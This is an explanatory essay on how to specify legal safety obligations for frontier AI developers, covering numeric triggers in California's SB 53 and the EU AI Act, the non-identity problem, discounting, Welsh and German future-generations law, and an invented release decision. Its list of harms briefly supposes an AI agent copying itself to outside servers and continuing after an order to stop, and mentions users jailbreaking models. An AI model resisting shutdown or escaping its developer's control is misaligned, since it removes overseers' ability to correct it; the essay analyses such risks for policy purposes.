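# Specifying safety obligations for advanced AI across many harms without a single metric

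## What a safety obligation has to settle

A safety obligation is a duty, legal or voluntary, to prevent or reduce harm from an AI system. The most demanding ones concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, lists models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI as examples. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that only a handful of systems can be at the frontier at any one time, so any law about the frontier applies to a changing group of systems.

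These models are general-purpose, and most of the difficulty starts there. A ladder maker can list the ways in which ladders hurt people. A frontier developer has no such list, because the same model can fix an accountant's spreadsheet in the morning and search a bank's software for holes in the afternoon. Five kinds of harm dominate the discussion, and they have little in common:

- Help with weapons. Someone without laboratory training asks a model how to obtain and grow a dangerous pathogen, and gets usable instructions.
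- Cyberattack. A criminal uses a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, then locks the patient records.
- Loss of human control. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) copies itself to servers that its developer does not run, and carries on after the order to stop.
- Mass manipulation. A government has a model write a million false messages about an election, each fitted to its reader.
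- Slow damage to institutions. Courts receive so many plausible machine-written filings that judges stop reading any of them closely, though no single filing does harm that anyone could measure.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which groups the risks a little differently, finds that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm, while effects on employment and education are building up gradually. It describes the conditions that would trigger catastrophic risks, including loss of control, as still poorly understood. An obligation that covers all of these risks therefore has to rest partly on records of past harm and partly on forecasts.

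Schuett and colleagues give three reasons not to leave safety to the companies, even though they already test their models and publish safety policies: competition will likely push developers to spend too little on safety, much of the harm falls on outsiders, and the damages might exceed what a developer could pay. The third reason affects how an obligation should be drafted. A company that could never pay for a disaster has too little to fear from a lawsuit afterwards, so a duty that applies only after the harm won't deter it enough.

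### Five elements

Any obligation to prevent such harms, whether in a statute, a contract or a promise on a company's website, has to settle who owes it, to whom, what conduct or result it requires, how much is enough, and how anyone can show a breach.

It is hard to decide who owes a safety obligation because the company that trained a frontier model, the businesses that build products on it, and their users may each contribute to a harm. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its duties on whoever trained the model or began to train it. Responsibility can still be disputed when a user "jailbreaks" the model, meaning that he tricks it past its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, anticipates that developers might blame such a user for breaking the chain of causation between them and the harm. It would allow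 this defence only where the attack was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and then avoid liability because a user got past them.

The same paper holds that developers owe care to their customers and may owe it to other people who use or interact with their products. Most of the harms listed above fall on patients and voters who never dealt with the developer. Some would fall on people born after the decision that affects them, who cannot sue anybody. One way around this problem is to make the developer answerable to the public at large and have an official enforce the duty. California did this in SB 53, under which only the Attorney General can seek penalties. Under that statute, at least, an injured person depends on the Attorney General's willingness to act.

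The obligation must also specify what it requires. Schuett and colleagues collect six families of requirement from the literature: assess the risks, install safety and security measures, keep risk below set thresholds, allow outside scrutiny, disclose information, and organise the company so that somebody is in charge of risk. The thresholds require a result, while the other five require conduct. A developer can run every required test and still release a model that helps to kill people, in which case it has met a duty of conduct but failed a duty of result. The reverse is true of a developer that skips the tests but happens to release a model that does no harm.

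The hardest question is how much precaution is enough. A developer that releases a useful model cannot eliminate the chance of harm, so someone has to decide when it may stop adding precautions. Negligence law requires reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible developer would take in the circumstances. Safety regulators in some fields use tolerable risk, a level of risk that a company may run under certain conditions, usually that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The newer AI statutes rely on the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In SB 53, for example, the opening findings refer to "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, while the binding text requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

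The last thing to settle is proof. The developer holds most of the records, but somebody else usually has to make the case against it. *Operational Agency* (2026), another legal paper, proposes that courts treat the robustness of the safeguards, the human oversight the developer arranged and the constraints it chose in training as evidence of whether it took reasonable care. Who carries the burden of proof also depends on timing. Damages and fines come after the event, and the injured party or the regulator normally has to show the breach. A licence or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) comes before the event, and the developer has to provide the proof.

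The text of an obligation can leave some elements unspecified. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", an example from Schuett and colleagues, specifies a result but not the other four elements. Someone eventually fills those in, whether the developer when it reads the sentence, a regulator during an inspection, or a judge after the harm has happened.

### Rules, general duties and metrics

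Rules and general duties differ in when their content is decided. A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts, as with a named test that has a pass mark, while a general duty gets its content when someone applies it to a case. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of legal commands, draws the distinction this way and calls general duties "standards". Schuett and colleagues call them "principles" and use driving as an example. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, which the driver knows before setting out and a camera can check. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a general duty. The driver must first judge what is reasonable given the fog, traffic and state of the road, and an official may later disagree.

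Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a command gets its content from how detailed that content is. A rule can be as crude as a single number, while a court applying a general duty may draw very fine distinctions between cases. In practice, the line between rules and general duties is not sharp. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that a developer must evaluate a frontier AI system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This rule fixes the timing but leaves open which capabilities count as dangerous and how thorough the evaluation must be, so it contains a small general duty. Schuett and colleagues accept this and treat the choice between rules and general duties as a matter of degree.

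A metric is a quantity that people can measure and compare, such as deaths, dollars, computing power or a yearly probability. Rules often contain metrics, but some, such as "No release without an outside audit", do not.

### Three jobs for a number

Numbers turn up in AI law in three different roles, and a good deal of confused argument comes from mixing them up.

A number can serve as the trigger that decides which models or companies an obligation covers. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with yearly revenues above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify the general-purpose models that it treats as posing systemic risk. Besides computing power, Bommasani and colleagues describe triggers based on the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of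 building the model, the model's test results, and its reach (such as how many businesses use it).

None of these works well alone. Headcount would miss small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek, which Bommasani and colleagues cite. Test results and reach are most closely tied to the danger, but a developer learns the results only after training and the reach only after release, which is too late for a duty about how to train. A developer can estimate computing power in advance, which is one good reason to use it, even though, as Schuett and colleagues warn, it is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. Both papers conclude that computing power can serve as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny.

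A number can also serve as a measure of harm. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a catastrophic risk by reference to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer can use this definition to identify which outcomes to look for. The definition does not make 50 deaths acceptable, and it gives no figure for how likely the outcome has to be, instead requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Counting deaths, injuries and property damage from single incidents also leaves out gradual harms, such as courts slowly ceasing to read their filings.

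A number can also set a limit on risk that nobody may exceed. American law caps lead in the accessible parts of children's products at 100 parts per million, and a toy over that limit is illegal however careful its maker was. The AI counterpart would be a maximum permitted yearly probability of some catastrophe. SB 53 sets no such figure and instead requires large developers to describe their own thresholds. A legislature might hesitate to set one because a laboratory can test a toy for lead but has no comparable test for a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe.

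A law can use a number for one job and a general duty for another. "Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm" has a numerical trigger but no numerical limit. Computing power measures danger badly, but this is a much smaller problem for a trigger than for a limit. Someone who doubts that one number can capture all the harms of AI therefore need not object to numbers in AI law, since the doubt concerns measures of harm and limits on risk.

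### An invented release decision

Abstract talk about "many harms" hides how awkward the choices are. The following case is invented, and no real company or model stands behind its figures. A frontier developer has finished a model and must decide whether to release it. Its safety team reports that release would bring:

- (A) a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths;
- (B) a certain loss of $200 million, spread over small firms;
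- (C) damage to public trust that nobody can count;
- (D) a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of permanent loss of human control.

The five elements raise different problems in each line. The small firms in (B) could in principle sue, but each has lost only a little and may never learn why. (C) harms nobody in particular, so it is unclear who would complain or what proof they would bring. The permanent loss of control in (D) would mostly affect people not yet born. (A) has the most familiar form, but the word "contributing" leaves open how much of the blame belongs to the developer and how much to whoever used the model.

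### From promises to statutes

For a while frontier developers settled all five elements for themselves. Several made voluntary safety commitments in 2023, after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. That year the European Union passed its AI Act, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He then convened the group of experts that reported in June 2025. SB 53 drew on their work, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, gives these dates and describes the act as the first frontier AI safety legislation in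 the country. According to the legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The act requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and it requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

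## Duties to people who do not yet exist

A frontier model might harm people born after its release, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can owe these future people anything. The case for a duty is that a release can affect people born later, and a person's date of birth does not by itself reduce what others owe them, so developers owe future people care.

The conclusion does not follow without a third premise, that developers owe care to anyone a release might foreseeably harm. Negligence law has a similar principle for living people. But a release can affect people without harming them, and most of the philosophical difficulty is in showing that a release that affects future people also harms them.

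The people a model may affect in the future fall into three groups. The first is people already alive, such as a child who is four today and may well be alive in 2100. A developer owes her whatever it owes anybody else. The second is people who will be born whatever the developer decides, including those whose mothers are already pregnant on the day of release. The third is people whose existence depends on the decision to release the model. If the developer had held it back, their parents would have had other children, or none.

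### Testing the premises

Many effects of releasing a model are temporary. Customers replace a model within a year or two, and a wrong answer about a tax return will not matter to anyone in 2100. Other effects last. A developer cannot recall model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) after publishing them, and instructions for growing a pathogen stay usable for as long as anyone keeps a copy. If judges stop reading filings closely, the next generation will inherit worse courts.

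Later people may also repair the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* says that a policy that uses up natural resources may do no lasting harm if later generations have, and can afford, technology that lets them adapt. A vaccine could likewise prevent lasting harm from a pathogen. The first premise therefore holds only for harms that outlast both the model and the likely repairs, and many possible harms would not.

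The second premise is stronger. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass, the same child would have walked through unhurt. Parfit rejects the view that morality binds only people who can help or hurt one another, which would mean the child has no claim on him. He compares distance in time with distance in space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood, when he should have known there might be people in it, is grossly negligent even though he cannot see or name the person he hits.

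An AI developer's carelessness can also harm people who are not yet born. Suppose an engineer skips a routine check on the servers that hold an unreleased model, a thief copies the weights, and forty years later somebody uses the copy to kill people. The skipped check changed nothing in the lives of the victims' parents, so we can assume that the same victims would have been born either way. Parfit describes a similar case in his 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, in which a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste and the leak kills thousands two centuries later. The objection to the technician's conduct is obvious, since it was worse for the people it killed. An objection to releasing a model to the whole world is harder to state, because the release changes who is born.

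### The non-identity problem

Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell. Parfit deliberately claims only that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed. Any child they had instead would have been someone else.

Small events change who is born by shifting when people conceive. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television broadcasts an hour early each night and so affected thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist if their parents had stayed at home. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom change jobs or cities because of it, must have similar effects. These effects spread because different children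 grow up to have different children. Parfit thinks that after a century or two, nobody in the community would have existed if it had taken a different course.

He then supposes that a community chooses between two energy policies. The Risky Policy gives a slightly higher standard of living for two hundred years, after which it causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The Safe Policy does neither. The community picks the Risky Policy, and an argument in its defence runs as follows:

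1. A choice is wrong only if it is worse for someone who at some time lives.
2. The victims of the catastrophe would never have existed under the Safe Policy.
3. Their lives, even with the catastrophe, are worth living.
4. So the Risky Policy is not worse for them than the alternative, and if giving someone a good life counts as a benefit, it even benefits them.
5. Since it is worse for nobody else either, it is not wrong.

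The same argument applies to the energy policy and to releasing a model that makes people richer for two centuries and then contributes to a disaster. Parfit rejects the conclusion, so he also rejects the first step, which he labels "Wrongs Require Victims". The non-identity problem is to explain what is wrong with such a choice if it makes no one worse off.

Two simple analogies fail to explain what is wrong with the community's choice. The first is a drunk driver whose victim loses a leg and so escapes conscription and death in a war. We still blame the driver, but he could not have known that the crash would turn out well for his victim, whereas a community that understands the point about identity knows that its choice will be worse for nobody. The second is a surgeon who scars a patient's face to save her sight, but it is unclear whether existence is a compensating benefit in the way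 that sight is.

In Parfit's best-known example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby and gives him a poor start in life. We want to tell her that waiting would have been better for her child, but if she had waited, this child would not exist. The claim can seem true if "her child" means whichever child she has, but waiting still would not have made this child better off. Parfit compares this to a general who always ends up on the winning side because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose, which shows no military skill.

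The essay adds a second girl, who will soon become sterile and can have a child only now. Her child gets the same poor start, yet she seems to have done nothing wrong. The two girls' choices affect their actual children in the same way, so the objection to the first girl must concern the better-off child she could have had instead. Parfit generalizes this into a principle he calls Q, which holds that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is the worse one.

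Parfit tests whether it matters that nobody is worse off by comparing two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. The first would treat pregnant women and so cure 1,000 children a year of a handicap. The second would advise women to delay conception by two months, so that 1,000 healthy children would be born each year instead of 1,000 different, handicapped ones. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the second would be worse for no one. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile and concludes that the fact of non-identity makes no moral difference. He concedes that some people disagree, and in the earlier essay he admits that if he shared their intuitions, he would be tempted to suppress the argument for fear that readers would stop caring about the distant effects of policy.

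### The main replies

Some philosophers accept that the choice is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that this view can seem reasonable for a narrow class of family decisions. For example, few would say that your parents did wrong by having you when one of them could have found a partner with better genes. The view is much harder to accept for a policy that kills thousands of people.

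A more common reply drops the requirement of a victim and compares the lives people lead, whoever they are. Q does this, but only when the same number of people would live in each outcome, and a major release would surely change how many people live as well as which ones. Parfit thought a wider principle was needed. He called it Theory X but had not found it. The obvious candidate ranks outcomes by total wellbeing. On that view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be a better outcome than a smaller population whose lives are very good. Parfit found that conclusion repugnant, and most moral philosophers still do.

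Others hold that there is a victim but define harm differently. On the threshold view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, an action harms a person if it leaves him below a level that everyone is owed, and this includes bringing him into existence below that level. No comparison with his non-existence is necessary. But on this view a thief who takes a rich man's spare car does not harm him, because the man remains far above any sensible threshold. To include such cases, one can count an act as harmful if it either leaves someone below the threshold or makes him worse off than he would have been. Cancelling the pregnancy programme then looks worse than cancelling the preconception programme, because it is harmful in both ways, and that may conflict with Parfit's judgment that they are equal.

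An appeal to rights faces the problem of consent. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been fourteen when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If he had a right to a better start, he could waive it. Parfit allows that others might not waive theirs, so rights may carry some weight. According to the encyclopedia, a person can still have a legitimate complaint about how he came into the world without wishing he had never been born.

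Some philosophers also argue that, before a choice is made, any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist under either option, so the bad choice did not give its victims a better chance of existing than the good one would have. This reply works only for some cases. Others judge the agent's motives and character instead of the outcome. On their account, a developer that ignored a known danger to people in the next century acted badly, whoever those people turn out to be.

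A duty to prevent severe harm to future people can leave open the choice between the threshold view and Parfit's principle Q. A pathogen that kills people, or a regime that enslaves them, leaves its victims below any plausible threshold. It is also objectionable under Q, which compares how well off people are in outcomes where the same number of people live. The two views disagree about milder cases. Parfit's Lesser Depletion, for example, is objectionable under Q but not under the threshold view, because it is a policy that leaves people two centuries from now much better off than we are, though less well off than other people could have been.

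### Whether a duty needs someone to hold the right

Another objection is that people who do not exist cannot have anything, including rights, and that there is no duty without a right-holder. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Richard De George making this argument. Its answer is that future people will have rights when they live, based on the interests they have then, and that we can act now in ways that violate those rights later. On this view, the man who leaves the glass can violate the child's future rights even if the child has none today.

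How well rights can ground duties to future people depends on what a right is. Under the will theory, a right-holder must be able to demand or waive what the right protects, and nobody born in 2150 can do that to a company operating in 2026. Under the interest theory, the right only has to protect something that matters to the person. A legislature doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it can impose duties that no particular person can waive, as many laws already do. SB 53 takes this approach, and the Attorney General enforces it. The will theorists' objection still matters in practice, because if the people a duty protects cannot demand compliance, a statute has to appoint somebody who can.

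### Extinction

If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no future people to harm. On the threshold view, future people would have no complaint, because none of them would exist below the threshold. Q does not apply, because the number of people differs between the outcomes. Theories that require a victim count only the people alive at the time. The philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on non-identity, says that we favor "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". The total view counts every happy life that would have followed as a loss, which can make extinction outweigh all other risks put together.

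An obligation to prevent extinction can be justified by counting only people alive today. In the invented release decision, line (D) was a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of permanent loss of human control. If that meant the death of all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. Line (A), a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, has an expected toll of one tenth of a death per year. Line (D) therefore deserves more attention even if unborn lives are given no value. Counting them would affect how much more precaution is justified, and people disagree very widely about that.

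People might survive a loss of control but live for generations under AI systems that they could no longer correct. Those later generations would be victims, and the non-identity problem would apply to them, since nearly all of them would owe their existence to the events that trapped them.

### Uncertainty and discounting

A developer can rarely predict what its model will have done by 2126, so it has good reason to give a vague fear less weight than a well-supported forecast. But this uncertainty does not justify discounting every distant harm by a fixed percentage, because some events become more likely as more time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a given policy is more likely to have changed, or a given resource to have run out, in the distant future than by next year. Similarly, a file that must be guarded forever is more likely to have been stolen the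 longer it has been kept.

Discounting reduces the weight of a harm by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of the same harm today. At 3% a year, a harm 100 years away counts for about one nineteenth as much as it would today. The table shows how many deaths today would weigh the same as 1,000 later ones.

| Yearly rate | In 50 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
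|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 608 | 370 | 137 |
| 3% | 228 | 52 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 87 | 7.6 | 0.06 |

Parfit uses the example of nuclear waste. If we discount future deaths at 5% a year, one death next year outweighs more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit thinks this is indefensible. He accepts only that distance in time roughly correlates with things that do matter, such as how predictable an effect is.

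Economists have a better argument for discounting when the subject is money. They often write the discount rate as *r* = δ + η*g*, where *g* is the growth of consumption, η is how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the discount applied to an effect only because it comes later. With growth of 2%, η of 1 and δ of 1%, the rate is 3%. The growth term makes sense for the $200 million loss in line (B), since a richer society would feel it less. It makes much less sense for deaths, because a death is no less bad in a rich country. It also assumes growth that a bad enough catastrophe would end. Parfit's objection applies directly to δ. A regulator that accepts it could still discount money and multiply a harm by its probability, but that multiplication already accounts for uncertainty, so the regulator shouldn't discount deaths for it again.

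### Two courts on negligence before conception

American courts have faced a modest version of these questions. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1977, a hospital had transfused Rh-positive blood into a thirteen-year-old girl whose own blood was Rh-negative. She discovered the mistake years later, when she was pregnant, and her daughter was born early and ill. The court allowed the daughter's claim, although the transfusions came years before she was conceived. Courts already let children sue for injuries in the womb even when the defendant could not have known they existed, and the judges saw no logic in refusing a child because she was conceived after the negligent act.

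New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991). A woman had taken DES, a drug against miscarriage, while pregnant. According to the lawsuit, the drug deformed her daughter's reproductive system, and as a result her granddaughter was born prematurely and with cerebral palsy. The court refused the granddaughter's claim. To keep liability within manageable bounds, it limited claims to people who had taken the drug or been exposed to it in the womb. It also worried that unlimited liability would discourage research and keep useful drugs off the market. AI developers could make nearly the same argument.

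The New York judges in *Enright* limited who could sue for damages. They did not hold that the granddaughter mattered less because of when she was born. Someone can therefore accept both premises of the argument and still agree with *Enright*, as long as a regulator or another body enforces the duty that private claimants cannot. Without that enforcement, the limit leaves the maker with less reason to care about the third generation.

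Both courts dealt with an injury to a particular child and did not ask whether she would have existed if the defendant had been careful, so neither decision depended on the non-identity problem. This approach was reasonable for one hospital and one family, where no one could predict any effect on who would be born. Parfit says that we can treat such cases as though the same people would exist either way.

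### The Welsh experiment

Wales has tried a general duty towards future people at national scale. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to "carry out sustainable development", which means meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. *Hope-Bearing Legislation?* (Stokes and Smyth, 2024) counts 48 bodies under this duty. The Act sets seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language. Each body must publish its own objectives for contributing to these goals and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives.

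Welsh ministers publish a list of national indicators, such as healthy life expectancy and the share of babies born underweight, rather than adding the goals together, so that a gain on one cannot hide a loss on another. A Future Generations Commissioner is the nearest thing that unborn Welsh people have to a representative. She advises the public bodies, reviews their conduct and makes recommendations, but she cannot overturn their decisions.

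The first attempt to use the Act in court challenged the closure of Cymer Afan Comprehensive School in Neath Port Talbot. The High Court refused permission for judicial review on 12 March 2019. According to BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, Mrs Justice Lambert held that there was no arguable case that the Act did more than create a high-level duty that was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and that "applies to a class rather than individuals". Judicial review was therefore the wrong way to enforce it. She also found the closure consistent with the council's published objectives. The campaigners' barrister called the law toothless.

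11KBW (2019), the barristers' chambers that represented the council, gives a different account. It reports that the court assumed in the claimant's favor that she could sue under the Act, but refused permission because the council had complied with it. The two accounts agree on the result and on the council's compliance, but differ on how much the judge decided about the larger question. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, told the BBC that a case at such an early stage would set no precedent. A second school closure reached the High Court in June 2022. *Llanfihangel Rhydithon C.P. School and Judicial Review* (2022), published by the defendant, Powys County Council, reports that Mrs Justice Steyn refused permission in that case too and rejected the argument based on the Act.

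Stokes and Smyth think critics dismiss the statute too quickly, because some of its duties are easier to enforce than others. A court could determine whether a body has published its objectives, which is a question of fact. It could also check whether the body took long-term effects into account, though the body normally decides how much weight to give them. The duty to take "all reasonable steps" is harder to enforce, since judges would intervene only if the body had behaved quite irrationally. Even there, if a body flagrantly departed from its own published statement, the court could judge it against that statement. As of 2024, however, no court had enforced any part of the Act.

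Future people are always a class, because nobody can identify the individuals. If, as the judge reportedly reasoned, a duty to a class cannot support a legal claim, then an AI law's duty to future people cannot support one either, however carefully it is worded. The exception would be a statute that names an enforcer with real powers, rather than an adviser as Wales did.

### States, precaution and AI statutes

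International law has been more cautious about duties to future people. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice held in an advisory opinion on climate change that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It described the required diligence as stringent and said that a state can fall short by not regulating private companies. But it treated fairness between generations only as a guide to interpreting rules that already bind states. Germany's constitutional court had gone further in 2021, when it struck down part of a national climate statute for leaving too much of the effort to later years, but it was applying a clause of the German constitution. The International Court's opinion is not binding and concerned greenhouse gases, but its structure carries over to AI, in that a state is responsible for failing to supervise companies even when it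 has done no damage itself.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for such a duty for AI. They write that experts disagree on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but most accept that it is above zero. In a 2022 survey, over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The precautionary principle holds that states should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the damage might be irreversible. Druzin and colleagues argue that this is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI.

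The argument's proponents acknowledge that the exact content of the principle is still disputed, and its legal status is the argument's weak point. Even a state that accepted the principle would still have to decide how much precaution to take, and how to weigh the harm of delaying a useful medicine against the harm of releasing a dangerous model. The argument also depends less on future people than one might expect, because extinction would violate the right to life of everyone now living, which is a sufficient starting point.

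Enacted AI laws do not yet mention future people. Druzin and colleagues criticize the European Union's AI Act for not directly addressing extinction, although it requires that people be able to shut certain systems down safely. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. California's SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control among its catastrophic risks, and it counts deaths and serious injuries regardless of when the victims were born. A person born in 2035 and killed in 2060 would count like any other. But the risk must be foreseeable and material when the developer assesses it, which will exclude most harms a century away.

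A legislature could remove the doubt with two sentences. One would extend the duty to "any person, whether born before or after the release". The other would bar a developer from arguing in its defense that the victim would not otherwise have existed. When disabled children sued doctors for letting them be born, most American courts refused to compare life with a disability to no life, and a developer's lawyers would cite those cases.

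## Why the harms of advanced AI do not reduce to one number

Climate law has a shared number that AI law lacks. Scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given limit, and a court can compare a government's plans with that estimate. Germany's highest court did so in *Neubauer*, in which young people and others challenged the national climate statute.

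### The German carbon budget

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) starts from the German state's general constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life. The legislature had made this duty more specific by adopting the Paris target of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. To compare that target with a schedule of emissions, the judges had to convert temperature into an amount of carbon dioxide. Warming rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so each temperature limit corresponds to a remaining budget of emissions.

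The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated the world's remaining carbon dioxide budget from 2018 at 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 1,170 gigatonnes for 2°C. The German government's advisory council on the environment, the SRU, used a target of 1.75°C. It gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population, which came to 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020. The statute's annual limits up to 2030 totalled about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases, of which just over 6 were carbon dioxide. That would leave less than 1 gigatonne after 2030, barely enough for one more year.

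The judges used the budget to show that the statute left most of the burden for later, but they refused to treat 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact benchmark. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions came to 400 gigatonnes in either direction, almost as much as the whole 1.5°C budget, and population was only one of several ways to divide the total among countries. The judges therefore did not find that the limits up to 2030 broke the duty to protect the climate. They found a breach because the statute lacked adequate provisions for the years from 2031, when people might face drastic restrictions on their freedom, and they gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to add them. A rough number was enough for this finding, because any plausible budget would be much smaller by 2030.

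Buser (2022) argues in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* that the Court left the legislature too much freedom. He thinks it could have narrowed the uncertainty by setting a minimum method for calculating Germany's share and adjusting the burden of proof. He also finds it counterintuitive that doubt about such a grave danger gave the legislature more freedom.

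The political effect was larger than the legal one. *Fünf Jahre Klima-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Greipl and Hugo, 2026) reports that parliament raised the required cut in emissions by 2030 from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved the climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045. Three years after the ruling, SRU's *Wo stehen wir beim CO₂-Budget?* (2024) put Germany's remaining CO₂ budget for 1.5°C at zero.

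A national budget also does not set an emissions limit for any one company. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe worked out budgets for BMW and Mercedes and sued to stop them selling cars with combustion engines after 2030, but lost. According to trend's *Klimaklage in Deutschland gegen BMW und Mercedes gescheitert*, the presiding judge pointed out at the hearing in March 2026 that the state had not allotted the companies any budget. If somebody calculated a total of acceptable AI risk, a legislature would likewise have to divide it among developers before a court could hold any of them to a share.

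The carbon budget measures the shared cause of heatwaves, floods and failed harvests, which differ from one another as much as the harms of AI do. This works because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a steelworks or a car. Help with a pathogen and an excess of court filings have no comparable shared cause that anyone can measure. Computing power is the nearest candidate, but lawmakers use it mainly as a trigger for obligations. A single number for AI would therefore have to measure the harms themselves.

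### Pricing the invented release

The simplest way to reduce these harms to one number would be to count deaths and dollars and convert one into the other. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This figure is a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people, not an amount anyone would accept in exchange for being killed.

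Multiplying each harm by its probability then gives an expected loss. The results for the invented release decision, with each life valued at $10 million, are as follows.

| Harm | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| (A) 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.1 deaths × $10 million | $1 million a year |
| (B) Certain loss spread over small firms | 1 × $200 million | $200 million |
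| (C) Damage to public trust | None possible | No entry |
| (D) 1 in 1,000,000 chance of permanent loss of human control | 8,000 deaths × $10 million | $80 billion |

The figure for (D) again assumes the death of everyone now alive. It makes up more than 99% of the total, so a developer that wanted to reduce its total expected loss would work on (D) and almost nothing else. But (D) also has the least evidence behind it. A safety team can base its estimate for (A) partly on past outbreaks and on tests of what the model tells novices. For (D), it has no past cases of permanent loss of control to count, and it could not distinguish a chance of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

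The weight given to future people matters too. Suppose 800 billion more people would live later if humanity kept control, and none of them would if it lost control. The total view gives those lives full weight, and the threshold view gives them none. The next table also includes a compromise that gives each of them one hundredth of the weight of a living person.

| Guess about (D) | Only people now alive | Later lives at 1% | Later lives at full weight |
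|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $160 billion | $8.08 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | $160 million | $8.08 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $80.8 million |

If the chance of (D) is 1 in a million, (D) ranks first regardless of how much weight future people get. At 1 in a billion, it ranks far above the small firms' $200 million in (B) if future lives count fully, but below it if only living people count. Counting only living people, (D) equals (B) at a chance of 1 in 400 million and falls below even the first year of (A) at 1 in 100 billion. Two careful teams could easily estimate the chance of (D) on opposite sides of 1 in 400 million.

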